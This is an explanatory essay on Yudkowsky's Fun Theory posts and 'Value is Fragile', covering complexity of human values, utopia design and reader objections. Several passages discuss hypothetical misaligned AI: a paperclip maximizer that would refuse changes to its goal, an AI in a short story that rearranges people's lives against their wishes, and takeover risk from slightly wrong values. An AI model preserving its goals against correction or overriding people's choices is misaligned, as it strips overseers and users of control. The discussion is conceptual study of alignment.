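# Yudkowsky's Fun Theory posts and "Value is Fragile"

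## What are these posts, and what ideas do they build on?

Fun Theory is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for the study of what would make life worth living in a future without scarcity or danger. Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher, wrote about it in a series of blog posts in December 2008 and January 2009. A few days after the last of them, he published *Value is Fragile*, which argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in detail. The Fun Theory posts try to describe those values, and *Value is Fragile* is about what happens if part of them is missing.

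These posts appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog about systematic errors in human thinking. *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a notice of the blog's launch, lists the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Hal Finney, Peter McCluskey and Yudkowsky among the founders, and links the blog to Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. By 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky were its main writers. Late that year they and colleagues debated there whether machine intelligence would arrive in one abrupt jump, and Yudkowsky began writing about fun as the debate was winding down.

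Yudkowsky published "Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun" on 17 December 2008. LessWrong's *The Fun Theory Sequence* lists 26 posts, including "The Uses of Fun (Theory)" of 2 January 2009, and the latest is "Higher Purpose" of 23 January. Yudkowsky added a guide to the series on 25 January and, a day later, *31 Laws of Fun*, a digest for novelists and futurists that leaves out the theory. *Value is Fragile*, which is not one of the 26, followed on 29 January. The next day he began "Three Worlds Collide", an eight-part story about humans who meet two alien species with very different morals, and he finished posting it on 6 February. Soon afterwards his posts moved to LessWrong, a new community site. The reader wedrifid, in a comment under *local ordinances of fun*, recalled that they served as the site's seed material.

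Yudkowsky wrote in *Value is Fragile* that its central claim relied on about three quarters of everything he had posted on Overcoming Bias. The post does not repeat those arguments, so readers will find most of the premises in his earlier posts.

### The essay of 2002

The series replaced an earlier attempt, *Singularity Fun Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2002), which addressed a worry common among transhumanists, people who hope to improve human minds and bodies through technology. They worried that a mind much cleverer than ours, with unlimited time, might run out of things to enjoy. Yudkowsky wanted to identify at least one kind of fun that never runs out and that nobody could dismiss as cheating. Directly stimulating the brain's pleasure center or deleting the capacity for boredom would count as cheating.

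Yudkowsky's candidate was solving new problems that break down into smaller problems. Someone who has never seen a Rubik's Cube has a lot of fun working out how to solve it, and much less solving it again. A smarter mind tires of the Cube sooner because it generalizes better, and may see a four-dimensional version as the same puzzle. But it can also take on problems that a slower mind could not follow. Yudkowsky guessed that the supply of these problems grows exponentially while intelligence grows linearly. His only evidence was the step from apes to humans, and he said he had no mathematics to back up the guess.

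Puzzles alone might not move people, so Yudkowsky added emotion. Eating gives pleasure at every stage, through smell, taste and chewing, rather than in one burst proportional to the calories. He proposed attaching emotional drives to new problems in the same layered way, so that progress on the parts feels good as well as success with the whole. Altruism was harder to include, since nobody can rescue a loved one if no one is ever in danger. His best suggestion was elaborate multiplayer games in which friends really need each other's help. Near the start he calls the recipe sufficient but not necessary for endless fun, but later he calls it both sufficient and necessary.

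In the essay, Yudkowsky was still far from the position of the later posts. He conceded that a drive to solve puzzles is arbitrary when viewed from a high enough level, and he did not know whether anyone could fix this. He also left room for an objective morality, one that would hold for every mind whatever its makeup. If there was one, he thought, fun would probably be beside the point and the essay "totally irrelevant". By January 2009 he had given up that reservation. *Value is Fragile* argues that any standard for improving on human morals itself exists in human brains, "and our brains alone". This changes the purpose of a theory of fun. If no outside standard will overrule human tastes, it is no defect that they are arbitrary, and a careful account of what people enjoy also describes what could be lost.

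### Three reasons to study fun

In the post of 2 January 2009, Yudkowsky gave morale as his first reason for the project. He argued that people do not work hard for a future they cannot imagine enjoying, and that nearly every utopia in literature looks like a terrible place to live, as George Orwell had complained of H. G. Wells's. The same failure of imagination helped opponents of longer lives, such as Leon Kass of President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics. The novelist Susan Ertz joked that millions of people who long for immortality cannot fill a rainy Sunday afternoon, which sounds like an argument against long life only until someone can describe a good way to spend the time. Philosophers had already pointed out flaws in the case against long life, but Yudkowsky wanted a counterexample, which he called a "eutopia", meaning a future that would actually be good to live in.

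The series was also a reply to theodicy, the defense of God's goodness in the face of evil. A believer may say that a world without hardship would be sterile, and that suffering teaches responsibility and self-reliance. Yudkowsky answers that someone who knows what makes a life good can name changes that would make the world both more pleasant and better for self-reliance. For example, losing both legs because another driver crashed into you does not seem like part of the best education for anyone. He only needs to describe a better world, not a perfect one. He called this the "fully general" reply, which is too strong, because it works only against defenses that rest on the benefits of hardship. A believer who holds that God's reasons lie beyond human understanding can accept every improvement he proposes and still defend God's goodness.

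His last reason leads to *Value is Fragile*. Yudkowsky thought that when people picture a future without humans, they subtract only a few obviously human things, such as a taste for peanut butter. They still imagine minds that find things beautiful, take satisfaction in finished work and get bored with repetition. These traits seem universal because they have nothing to do with physical details such as having ten fingers. He spelled out what a worthwhile life requires partly to expose these assumptions, and so to show how little of value would remain if something with randomly chosen goals remade the galaxy.

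### Goals, scores and paperclips

That last claim uses a few terms from philosophy and decision theory. A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something a person wants only because it leads to something else. Someone who takes a bus to see a friend values the ride instrumentally. If the friend moves in next door, the ride stops mattering, but the friendship matters as much as before.

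A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. An expected utility maximizer is an agent that always picks the action with the highest average score, weighted by probability. In symbols, the agent compares actions by

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where U(o) is the score of outcome o, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome given action a, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Suppose that the score is the number of paperclips in existence. One action yields 10 paperclips for certain, and another gives an even chance of 30 or none. The averages are 10 and 15, so the agent gambles.

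This agent is a small version of the paperclip maximizer, the standard example of a powerful agent whose only goal is something people find worthless. The paperclip maximizer need not be stupid or hostile. It may know a great deal about what people love, but it uses that knowledge only to produce paperclips. A maximizer's scores can reward anything, but its preferences must be consistent. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no utility function over the three, because no assignment of scores fits those preferences. People sometimes choose in such circles, so "the human utility function" is an idealization.

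### How selection for one thing produced many desires

Yudkowsky holds that humans have many terminal values and that no simple principle sums them up. He had argued for this complexity-of-value thesis on the blog a year before the Fun Theory series. *Thou Art Godshatter*, from 13 November 2007, starts from a puzzle about evolution. Natural selection favors genes only for how many copies of themselves they leave, including copies in relatives, which biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. Yet hardly anybody wants inclusive genetic fitness, and people use condoms, eat sweets that harm them and listen to Bach.

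An animal that cared only about its genetic fitness is possible in principle. It would need no separate appetite for food, because it would eat knowing that starving animals leave no offspring. It would ignore sweets once they stopped being good for it. But such an animal would need the concept of fitness and a great deal of knowledge about what promotes it, and biologists worked most of this out only in the last century. Natural selection could not supply that understanding, because it works without foresight. It keeps whatever variations happened to leave more descendants, one small change at a time.

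Evolution produced brains with built-in rewards rather than a single goal of reproducing. An animal doesn't have to work out that sugar in autumn becomes the fat that carries it through winter, so that it can mate in spring. The fruit tastes good, so the animal looks for more. Each reward closely followed a behavior and, over the long run, went along with reproduction. Separate rewards evolved for food, sex, status, alliances, the care of children and the discovery of useful truths. When human ancestors became able to reason about distant consequences, they used this ability to get more of what they already liked, and their motives were not rebuilt around fitness. Their surroundings then changed and the link between reward and reproduction weakened, but the desires stayed. In Yudkowsky's phrase, the one goal had splintered into "a thousand shards of desire".

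This evolutionary account is fairly conventional biology. It removes a reason to expect human values to be simple, but does not prove that they are complex. A hedonist can accept the account and reply that selection built many sources of pleasure, but only pleasure is worth having in itself. Yudkowsky needs a further argument against this reply, and he gave one in "Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)" (22 November 2007). He says there that he wants to make real scientific discoveries and would not accept a pill that gave him only the joy of having made one. Readers who share that reaction have some evidence that their own terminal values include more than pleasure, though this evidence rests on intuition and a determined hedonist can explain it away.

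### The burning building

If values are this numerous, a short statement of what somebody wants will leave most of them out. Yudkowsky showed this in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (24 November 2007) with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time with a probability that depends on the outcome, which makes some outcomes more likely. If the pump resets time with 99% probability when a fair coin lands heads and 1% probability when it lands tails, the odds of ending up with tails rise from 1:1 to 99:1. The pump only changes probabilities according to the rule its user enters, and it has no mind and doesn't understand English.

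Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you can't reach her because you are in a wheelchair. You point the pump's scanner at a photograph of her and tell the pump to favor outcomes in which she is farther from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, far from the center, so the outcome scores very well. The pump has an emergency button for regretted wishes, but a falling beam kills you before you can press it.

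If you amend the wish to rule out explosions, she might fall from a second-story window and break her neck. You could forbid that too, but you have to imagine each outcome and see that she would be dead or hurt before you can write an exception for it. A complete list would have to record how you would judge every possible course of events, including whether she is burned, whether the rescue leaves her terrified, and whether the family dog dies fetching a fireman. Yudkowsky also asks whether her life would be worth the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue, and whether the answer changes if she has eighteen months to live. Some finite description would capture all your judgments, but it would not necessarily be short. He concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A genie would be safe only if it shared all your standards, in which case you would not need to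 make a wish.

The story shows vividly what the wish leaves out, but much of the harm comes from how strongly the device favors higher-scoring outcomes. Yudkowsky illustrates graded wishes with a machine that pays out money, where an outcome ten times better gets ten times the weight. Say the same scale applied to the fire, and that without the pump a fire crew would carry your mother 50 meters clear one time in ten, while an explosion would throw her 200 meters one time in a million. Multiplying probability by distance gives the rescue a weight of 5 and the explosion 0.0002, so the rescue is still 25,000 times likelier. The building blows up only if the rule rewards extra distance far more steeply. A badly incomplete wish can therefore turn out well if the device favors higher scores only mildly, but it becomes deadly if the device searches hard for the highest score.

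The example does not involve an AI. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the post saying that it is about how much information human values contain, which bears on what a superintelligence would have to want. He was not claiming that a superintelligence would be unable to understand or predict those values.

The example also doesn't settle whether value is fragile. Complexity concerns how long a full description of human values would be, while fragility concerns how much would be lost through an error in that description, and either could hold without the other. A photograph takes millions of numbers to store, but you can corrupt thousands of them and still recognize the face. A safe's combination may be only six digits long, but five correct digits won't open it. Human values might be like the photograph, in which case a powerful agent with a slightly faulty copy would still build a good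 world, if not the best one. *On the fragility of values* takes roughly this view. It argues that values are easy to get wrong while someone is still defining them but reasonably robust once fully spelled out. Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim in *Value is Fragile*, where he writes, "Value isn't just complicated, it's fragile." He means that several human values, though not all, are each important enough that losing just that one would leave the future worthless. In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) defines the idea more generally. He calls value fragile if slightly different value systems lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimization, a search for the best-scoring outcome so thorough that it reaches outcomes unlike any seen before.

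## What does Fun Theory say a good future would contain?

In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky advises readers to judge a utopia by picturing an ordinary day for someone who has lived there a while, rather than by how it sounds when they first hear of it. A peasant worn out by labor would be delighted to learn that nobody in heaven works and that the streets are gold, but might be bored two months later. Most of his laws for a good future explain why a utopia that sounds appealing at first would be disappointing to live in.

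### Challenge and novelty

*High Challenge* (19 December 2008) argues that a good future would remove tedious work to make room for better work. Yudkowsky is responding to the old prediction that machines will do all the work and leave people free to play computer games. He points out that games also contain difficult tasks. If difficulty were what's wrong with work, games should have a program that takes over when the player gets stuck or, more simply, be easy from the start. Removing all the difficulty this way would leave the player staring forever at a screen that reads "YOU WIN".

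Some goals matter only for their results. If you had spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer and an alien offered you one for thirty dollars, you should buy it, because the patients' suffering outweighs your enjoyment of the search. But such a goal can't give meaning to a very long life, because you are done once you reach it. For the long run, Yudkowsky wants goals that are good to pursue. He calls these preferences over "4D states" (whole stretches of history) rather than "3D states" (how things stand at one moment). One reader objected that the distinction makes no difference, because memories of the journey are physically part of the final state. But a runner could have false memories of a race that never happened, and Yudkowsky thinks it matters that the other racers are real and that the runner could have lost.

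A challenge becomes less fun with repetition. *Complex Novelty* opens with a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* about Peer, a human mind running on a computer. Peer's software gives him a new passion at random intervals, and he has happily carved 162,329 table legs. Yudkowsky found this horrifying, because Peer learned nothing from the last leg that he hadn't learned from the earlier ones. In his account, fun lies on the border between the trivial and the impossible, and solving one problem makes others that teach the same lesson less fun.

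A mind that keeps getting smarter needs a supply of new problems that grows faster than the mind exhausts it. In 2002, Yudkowsky guessed without proof that the supply grows exponentially, and in 2008 he relied on a weaker assumption. If N measures the size of a mind, the number of problems it can represent grows like 2^N. He argued that even if the number of enjoyable problems grew only like N², they would last longer than anyone could bear to stay at one level of intelligence. Going from N = 100 to N = 200 multiplies N² by 4 and 2^N by about 10^30.

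He also appealed to the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time that a Turing machine (a very simple model of a computer) with a given number of internal states can run before stopping. Its first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. No single program can compute every value of the function, which suggests that larger machines keep behaving in new ways that take new insights to understand. Yudkowsky called this suggestive but inconclusive, and conceded that an eternity of slightly larger Turing machines might not be exciting. One commenter saw no difference between the nth irrelevant mathematical problem and the nth table leg.

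Yudkowsky's other laws partly address this complaint. Activities should engage the body and the senses, and they should have lasting consequences, because a series of great video games doesn't make a life story. Life should also keep improving in ways that people look forward to without knowing the details. *In Praise of Boredom* exempts breathing and the valuing of other minds from the need for novelty.

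### Running one's own life

Yudkowsky wants people to do more for themselves and to become stronger over time. He contrasts hunter-gatherers, who strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes, with the people in most utopias, who press buttons they don't understand. *Free to Optimize* describes two ways that help can undermine this goal. People who count on help may stop trying, as some heirs to large trust funds do. A powerful enough helper may also break the link between people's choices and what happens to them, even if they keep trying.

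Suppose an AI wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. Your work made no difference to the total, even though by one count you earned 99.975% of it, because the AI would have given you the whole million if it had foreseen that you would do nothing. Another AI gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do, and you finish with $1,999,750. This AI gave you 4,000 times as much but controlled your life less, because every dollar you earned added to your total. Yudkowsky admits that a preference for less control of this kind is awkward for a helper to satisfy, since it depends on how the AI reached its decision as well as on what it did.

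Yudkowsky's solution is a world with better rules and no further intervention. People build airplanes by learning how gravity works, rather than by praying to it, and they could work with kinder rules in the same way if those were stable and easy to understand. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody chose gravity. Alicorn, who answered the 31 laws in *local ordinances of fun*, pointed out that people in such a world would know someone was to blame for whatever they weren't allowed to do. Another reader doubted that the rules could be simple. A law of nature that prevented cruelty, for example, would have to recognize cruelty, which takes something close to intelligence.

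A guardian might do harm just by being there. *Amputation of Destiny* discusses the Culture, the rich and peaceful civilization of Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. Its citizens live for about four hundred years in perfect health, and superintelligent machines called Minds run their ships and cities. Banks wrote that the Culture could meet every desire from within except the urge not to feel useless, so it sends people out to improve less advanced civilizations. Yudkowsky thinks this fails because a Mind could do the same work better and almost instantly. He compares the citizens to the children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who tag along while the lion Aslan defeats the witch.

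Yudkowsky would either keep superior minds from competing with humans or give people emotions that let them accept being outclassed. He wanted the first superintelligence to be a machine without consciousness. Existing people could then grow smarter at a comfortable pace and decide for themselves what to do with the galaxy. A reader replied that somebody among six billion people would want to become a Mind at once and would then overshadow everyone else. Not everyone shares Yudkowsky's dislike of the Culture. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (Jacobs, 2009) quotes an interview in which Banks said he would absolutely live there and called it "my secular heaven".

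### When more options make life worse

Yudkowsky explains in *Harmful Options* why getting another option can leave people worse off, even though an ideally rational agent that knows what its options are worth could ignore any that are worse than what it has. People feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains, and choosing one dessert from a menu of fourteen instead of two means giving up thirteen desserts instead of one. Resisting temptation also takes effort.

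An option can spoil an activity even if nobody takes it. Yudkowsky imagines a video game with an always-visible corridor that bypasses every enemy and gives the same rewards. One commenter said that *Deus Ex: Human Revolution* has this flaw, because players can crawl past almost every obstacle through the ventilation system.

The evidence on large menus is weak. Yudkowsky relied on work by the psychologist Barry Schwartz, but a reader later pointed to research, reported by the economist Tyler Cowen in 2009, that found no significant effect from offering more choices. The corridor example doesn't depend on those experiments, because the problem there is that the shortcut makes the challenge feel unreal.

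A reader raised the possibility that someone might claim the right to remove harmful options. Yudkowsky replied that adults are very rarely justified in removing other adults' choices without their consent, though he thought much greater minds might be a different case. In "31 Laws of Fun," he suggests making things harder to get the more dangerous they are, so that by the time people can build a gun for themselves, they know what happens if they pull the trigger.

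### Other people

*Interpersonal Entanglement* (20 January 2009) starts from a joke in an online chat that living in a volcano lair with "catgirls" would be a big improvement for most of humanity. Yudkowsky treats this as a minimum standard that any serious utopia should beat. He uses "catgirl" for an artificial romantic partner without consciousness, and he objects to such partners because love is among the most complicated things people do. Lovers have to deal with another mind, and sympathy entangles their feelings with those of the other person. With a partner built to please, people would get the pleasure of love from something much simpler.

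A commenter replied that a designed partner need not be simple or easy. The world's best chess player might get more interesting games from a computer than from other people, and a companion could be similarly demanding. This answers the argument from complexity well, but Yudkowsky also argues in *High Challenge* that a person may want to love a real human being and not a convincing chatbot, even if that person would never discover the difference. A reader of *In Defense of Chatbot Romance* has since applied the worry about easy partners to actual chatbots, predicting that people will drift toward relationships that take less effort and will come to expect something different from each other.

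Yudkowsky agrees that men and women have a problem, because what they want from each other doesn't match well on average. He guesses that a few small psychological changes in both sexes could remove 90% of the needless frustration, though he gives no evidence for the figure. He also imagines a worse solution, in which men and women move to opposite ends of the galaxy to live with their ideal partners.

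His short story "Failed Utopia #4-2", posted the next day, is about a world like this. A man named Stephen finds himself with a woman made to suit him. An AI in the form of a shriveled creature tells him that his wife and daughter are alive and well and will have long, happy lives, but that he won't see them for a long time and their relationship will have changed by then. The AI's creator, "a fool who was very nearly wise", got only some of the AI's goals right. Everyone in the story can expect health and happiness, yet Stephen is devastated because he wanted his own family. Yudkowsky's readers disagreed about how bad this world would be. A reader who values family only for the happiness it brings has little reason to call this world a failure.

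### Pain and changes to the mind

Yudkowsky observes that an unskilled torturer can create more pain in thirty seconds than a skilled lover can create pleasure in thirty minutes. One remedy would keep some pain but make it proportionate. Touching a hot stove would still raise a blister, but two seconds of inattention would never put anyone in a wheelchair for life. Another remedy would abolish pain. He doesn't choose between them for the real world, but he says fiction can't use the second because, as he wrote in "Serious Stories", stories need conflict.

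A good life doesn't have to make a good story. In 2002 Yudkowsky had argued that human emotions evolved for a hostile universe, so a safe future might seem dull to readers today but still be exciting to live in. He considered keeping some "managed unhappiness" so that people could still do one another important favors, but he hoped for a better solution.

Abolishing pain would mean altering minds, and Yudkowsky is much more cautious about that than about altering bodies or surroundings. He would look first for a change to the environment, and then prefer small mental changes to large ones, because people can't imagine the results of large ones. A friend once told him he wanted a million years with catgirls, and Yudkowsky replied that he would get bored. The friend said he would edit his brain to prevent that, and Yudkowsky screamed. But he doesn't rule out altering minds, and his proposals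 for mismatched couples and overshadowed humans both allow some of it.

### Why a better world would shock us

In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky argues that a successful future would disturb anyone who arrived without time to adapt. He thinks Benjamin Franklin would find some of the present delightful and some of it disgusting or frightening, because the world has improved since Franklin's time. Customs can change a great deal. In the sixteenth century, for example, people set cats on fire for entertainment. Yudkowsky therefore distrusts any utopia that only confirms its author's opinions about politics or family life.

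A reader asked how anyone could know that Franklin would be wrong to be horrified. Another answered that basic values have hardly changed since the eighteenth century, and that the things that would upset Franklin are either actually bad, like nuclear weapons, or break taboos that people have rightly dropped. A third reader pointed out that the people who held those taboos probably counted them among their basic values. Bad futures would be shocking too, so the law is a reason not to reject a future just because it is strange, but it doesn't help anyone recognize a good one.

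### A utopia of leisure, repaired

Suppose Mara lives on a warm island where machines do all the work and supply whatever she asks for. A hidden guardian makes sure her plans succeed, and she has a companion designed to delight her. The first week is wonderful. The table applies Yudkowsky's laws to the months that follow.

| Feature of the island | What goes wrong | What the laws would change |
|---|---|---|
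| Machines do all the work | Challenge disappears along with the drudgery | Machines do the drudgery, and Mara takes on hard projects that can fail |
| She gets anything she asks for | She learns little and grows no stronger | She gets tools that she understands and makes more for herself |
| A guardian secures her success | Her choices no longer decide what happens | The same stable rules apply to everyone, and nobody arranges her life |
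| Her companion exists to please her | She has no other real mind to deal with | She lives among real people, perhaps with small changes that help couples get along |
| Every day is pleasant and much the same | She has no surprises and no life story | Her life improves in ways she can't fully foresee, and events have lasting effects |

Some of these changes conflict. If the machines can still finish Mara's boat whenever she asks, she has the same problem as the player in the game with the visible corridor, but if they can't, somebody has decided to withhold their help. Her projects also need a real chance of failure in a place where nothing terrible can happen. Yudkowsky did not work out how to satisfy all the laws at once and left that as an exercise for the reader.

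### Is inner experience enough?

The repairs assume that Mara cares about more than how she feels. A machine could instead give her the sensations of challenge, discovery and love while she lay still. Yudkowsky had already refused the pill that gives only the joy of discovery, and in *High Challenge* he answers that he doesn't want to become "a happy blob". But in the discussion of Alicorn's post, the commenter Mass_Driver was willing to enter a machine that simulated the best possible life, if it worked as advertised.

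Another commenter asked Mass_Driver to imagine being Abraham Lincoln. Inside the machine, Lincoln could free simulated slaves without a war, but the real ones would still be slaves. The commenter also described a friend going through a painful divorce, and said you could comfort the friend in simulation in half an hour. Swimmer963 replied that this would not accomplish the goal. So people who care about somebody outside the machine have a reason to stay out. But the examples don't show that Mass_Driver is mistaken about his own preferences, and they have less force in a future with no slaves to free and few friends in trouble.

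### Whose preferences, and how much do they settle?

Alicorn's main complaint was that the laws describe one person's tastes. She didn't want to eat bugs for fifty years on a fake savanna while she worked out how to fire pottery. She was happy for others to live by their own strength, but she objected to anyone enforcing it. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong writer, replied that the laws teach readers to notice what is wrong with proposed utopias, and that Yudkowsky never meant them as rules for an AI to impose. An AI would need a way of working out what the rules should be, in far more detail than any list could give. This answers her objection to enforcement, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on the human preferences the AI would start from.

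The commenter Roko doubted that those preferences contain enough information. If things are good only in relation to what people want, then the amount of detail in their wants limits how much anyone can improve the world. Roko estimated that a wish of 330 characters carries about 330 bits, which is too few to set every square of a 20-by-20 grid to black or white. Roko thought that satisfying the wants most people share would produce something like the Culture, and that people would then pick up new desires more or less at random and satisfy those. Carl Shulman objected that a short wish draws on a great deal of information already built into English and human concepts, and Roko accepted the point.

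Nesov answered with the number pi. A short formula fixes all of its digits, for example

π = 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …).

A formula for pi determines the ten-thousandth digit, even though nobody can read that digit off the formula. In the same way, human values might determine what would be best in a distant future that no human can imagine. Roko replied that the hundredth digit barely affects the size of pi, so late improvements to the world might matter just as little. Nesov suggested thinking of the digits as spread out in time, with each one important at its own time.

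Roko also worried that the outcome might depend on accidents, such as a person's hormone levels when making a wish. Nesov replied that calculating more digits of pi doesn't make the answer any more random. His analogy shows that a finite description can settle an unlimited number of questions, but not that human preferences are such a description. Unlike a formula for pi, which determines every digit, people's preferences conflict and may give no answer at all.

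### Purpose when nothing needs doing

Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would live for in a "solved world", where technology is fully developed and society is well run. Besides losing paid work, people would have no practical reason to exercise or study if machines or drugs could produce the same results with less effort. Bostrom finds several things that would still make life worth living, including pleasure, rich experience, activities that people do for their own sake, artificial purposes and ties to a culture or tradition. Golfers, for example, have an artificial purpose. They could carry the ball to the hole, but they take on the goal of getting it there with a club.

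Yudkowsky gives pleasure by itself a much smaller place than Bostrom does. He also tries to keep the world from being completely solved, by limiting what superior minds do and leaving people to decide the galaxy's future. But their views are closer than these differences suggest. In advising people to buy the cancer cure, Yudkowsky concedes that when a result matters enough, they should take it from whoever can supply it. In a future with few such problems left, most purpose would have to come from activities where it matters that you do them yourself, as it does for Bostrom's golfer.

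*David Udell's Shortform* suggests that people who want to do something significant within their own community could find plenty of meaning in such a future, but that those who need to make a practical difference to the world as a whole would mostly have to live without that.

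## Why would losing one value ruin the future, and does the argument hold?

The Fun Theory posts describe many things that a good future would need. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that losing just one of them could ruin it. He claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it have "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards by which people judge and revise their own morals, so including them leaves room for morals to change. Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand, and he thinks the future will look like that if things go right.

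Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose loss alone would ruin the future, not that this is true of every value. In *In Praise of Boredom*, posted eleven days earlier, he named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, though he called making such a list a fool's errand. He wrote there that losing one of them would remove most of the future's expected value, which is weaker than saying it would remove nearly all of it. He also thought humans might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just these few qualities. If he is right about the aliens, a few values are enough to preserve a good deal of what matters, and the requirement that the future inherit human values in detail looks too strict.

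### Three minds that each lack one value

Yudkowsky supports the thesis with three imaginary minds, each with nearly all human values. The first lacks boredom, so it finds a single excellent experience and replays it forever. The second wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels as if it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. The third makes real discoveries but doesn't value subjective experience, so its future has no conscious beings to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know whether this last case was possible, because consciousness still confused him.

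To illustrate the first case with made-up numbers, suppose that one experience is worth 10 the first time and each repeat is worth half as much as the one before. However often you repeat it, the total (10 + 5 + 2.5 + …) stays below 20. You could instead have a million different experiences worth 5 each. An agent that shares all your tastes but ignores repetition counts every repeat as worth the full 10.

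| Future | Actual worth | Worth by the agent's count |
|---|---|---|
| One experience, a million times | Under 20 | 10 million |
| A million varied experiences | 5 million | 5 million |

The agent chooses the repeats, and you get less than 1/250,000 of what you could have had. But this result depends on how fast the repeats lose their worth. If every repeat were worth at least 4, the agent's choice would be worth about 4 million, or 80% of the better future.

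People disagree about how bad endless repetition would be. In "An Even Deeper Atheism", Carlsmith mentions friends who would accept a future of the same optimal experience over and over, or of optimal experiences inside a machine. He is not a fan of experience machines, but he would still give up a lot to get a universe full of bliss instead of one full of paperclips. For people with these views, the minds without boredom or concern for reality would produce a disappointing future rather than a worthless one. The unconscious future is a stronger example because it contains nobody for whom anything could go well.

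### Would any intelligent mind get bored?

A powerful mind might develop boredom on its own. Any agent that doesn't yet know its best option has to divide its effort between exploring new options and exploiting the best one it has found. If boredom is simply what makes a mind explore, every successful mind should have some.

Yudkowsky answers that an efficient agent explores only while it expects to gain more than it uses up. Suppose that testing a new way to make paperclips uses up 1,000 paperclips and has a 1% chance of adding one paperclip a day from then on. On average, the test gains more paperclips than it uses only if more than 100,000 days remain. A paperclip maximizer with a million days left would run the test, but with 50,000 days left it would keep using its current method. Good ideas also get harder to find, so over time the maximizer would do less research and more manufacturing,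 always by the best method it knew. Human boredom probably evolved because it made our ancestors explore, but people now want novelty for its own sake.

Human boredom is also oddly specific. People want novelty at a level somewhere between very basic processes, such as breathing, and very general ones, such as learning from evidence. To us, changing the color of a few pixels doesn't make an old video game new. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who think it does and happily play one level of one game forever. He also imagines aliens so easily bored that they would lose interest in humanity after looking at one day of one human life. Both species value novelty, but neither draws the line between old and new where humans do.

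A reader objected that boredom is useful to any agent with a large space left to explore, and that Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer stops exploring only because he gave it a problem it could exhaust. This is a fair point about how long exploration might last, but it doesn't show that the agent would explore anything people care about. A search for better factory designs may produce endless novelty with nobody there to enjoy it. In a later essay on value fragility, Carlsmith notes that variety alone isn't enough, since the digits of pi and the static on a screen never repeat.

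### The reply to cosmopolitans

Yudkowsky expected some readers to find the argument narrow-minded. These "cosmopolitans" think that a civilization with utterly different goals could find great value in them, and that humans shouldn't impose their own tastes on the future. He grew up on the same science fiction and once agreed with them. He now replies that wanting a wonderful and varied universe is itself a human value, and that such a universe will appear only if someone who wants it works to create it. One reader added that a paperclip maximizer would fill the universe with paperclips rather than minds like its own, so even people who respect alien minds have no reason to give it control of the galaxy.

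A superintelligence whose goal was to make paperclips would judge any change to that goal by the goal itself. If it started to care about art, it would make fewer paperclips, so by its own standard the change would be a mistake. This is a reason to doubt that it would notice its goal was silly and change it, as a cosmopolitan might hope.

This reply works well for a mind with an arbitrary goal, but less well for aliens who evolved as we did. In the comments, Yudkowsky rated the chance that such aliens feel something like pleasure and pain as high, and the chance that they share our kind of boredom as medium. For a paperclip maximizer, he rated these chances as medium and low, respectively. A reader pointed out that the humans in "Three Worlds Collide" care about the welfare of aliens who inherited nothing from human morals. Yudkowsky answered that the story's aliens stand for disagreements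 among humans, not for real aliens. His estimates leave a reasonable chance that a future without human descendants would contain something of worth, which is hard to reconcile with a thesis about any future at all.

### Objections from 2009

Robin Hanson had read all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with the conclusion. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky replied that people judge the path evolution took by the values it gave them, so it naturally looks fortunate. This explains why humans approve of human values, but not how many other processes would produce values that humans could approve of. Hanson's doubt partly depends on that number.

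Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter, compared human values with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose function for scoring positions had about 8,000 parts. Tyler argued that you could throw them all away and rebuild something just as good if you knew the aim was to win at chess, and he thought human values were implementation details of the same kind. Another reader replied by imagining an emotional Deep Blue that loved those 8,000 things for their own sake and didn't care about winning. Replacing them with better chess-playing parts would destroy everything it valued. The analogy therefore works only if human values serve some further goal that people care about more. The obvious candidate is leaving descendants, which is what evolution selects for, but hardly anybody wants that above all else.

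Other readers questioned whether any agent would have the power to ruin everything. One agreed that an agent relentlessly pursuing a badly chosen goal would probably produce a dull universe, but said it would need an overwhelming and lasting advantage over everyone else. Wei Dai, another commenter, thought that many human values would survive naturally in futures without such an agent. A reader replied that the number that survived would not matter if a single critical one were lost. It remained unclear whether competition would preserve or eliminate the critical values.

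### How wrong is "slightly wrong"?

The researcher Katja Grace raised a different doubt in *But exactly how complex and fragile* (2019). She noticed that the usual examples leave out a whole value, such as consciousness, and doubted that real attempts to describe human values would fail that way. She thought a description might come quite close if a hundred people spent a hundred years writing down what they want, and she expected machine learning to do better than a single writer's hasty attempt.

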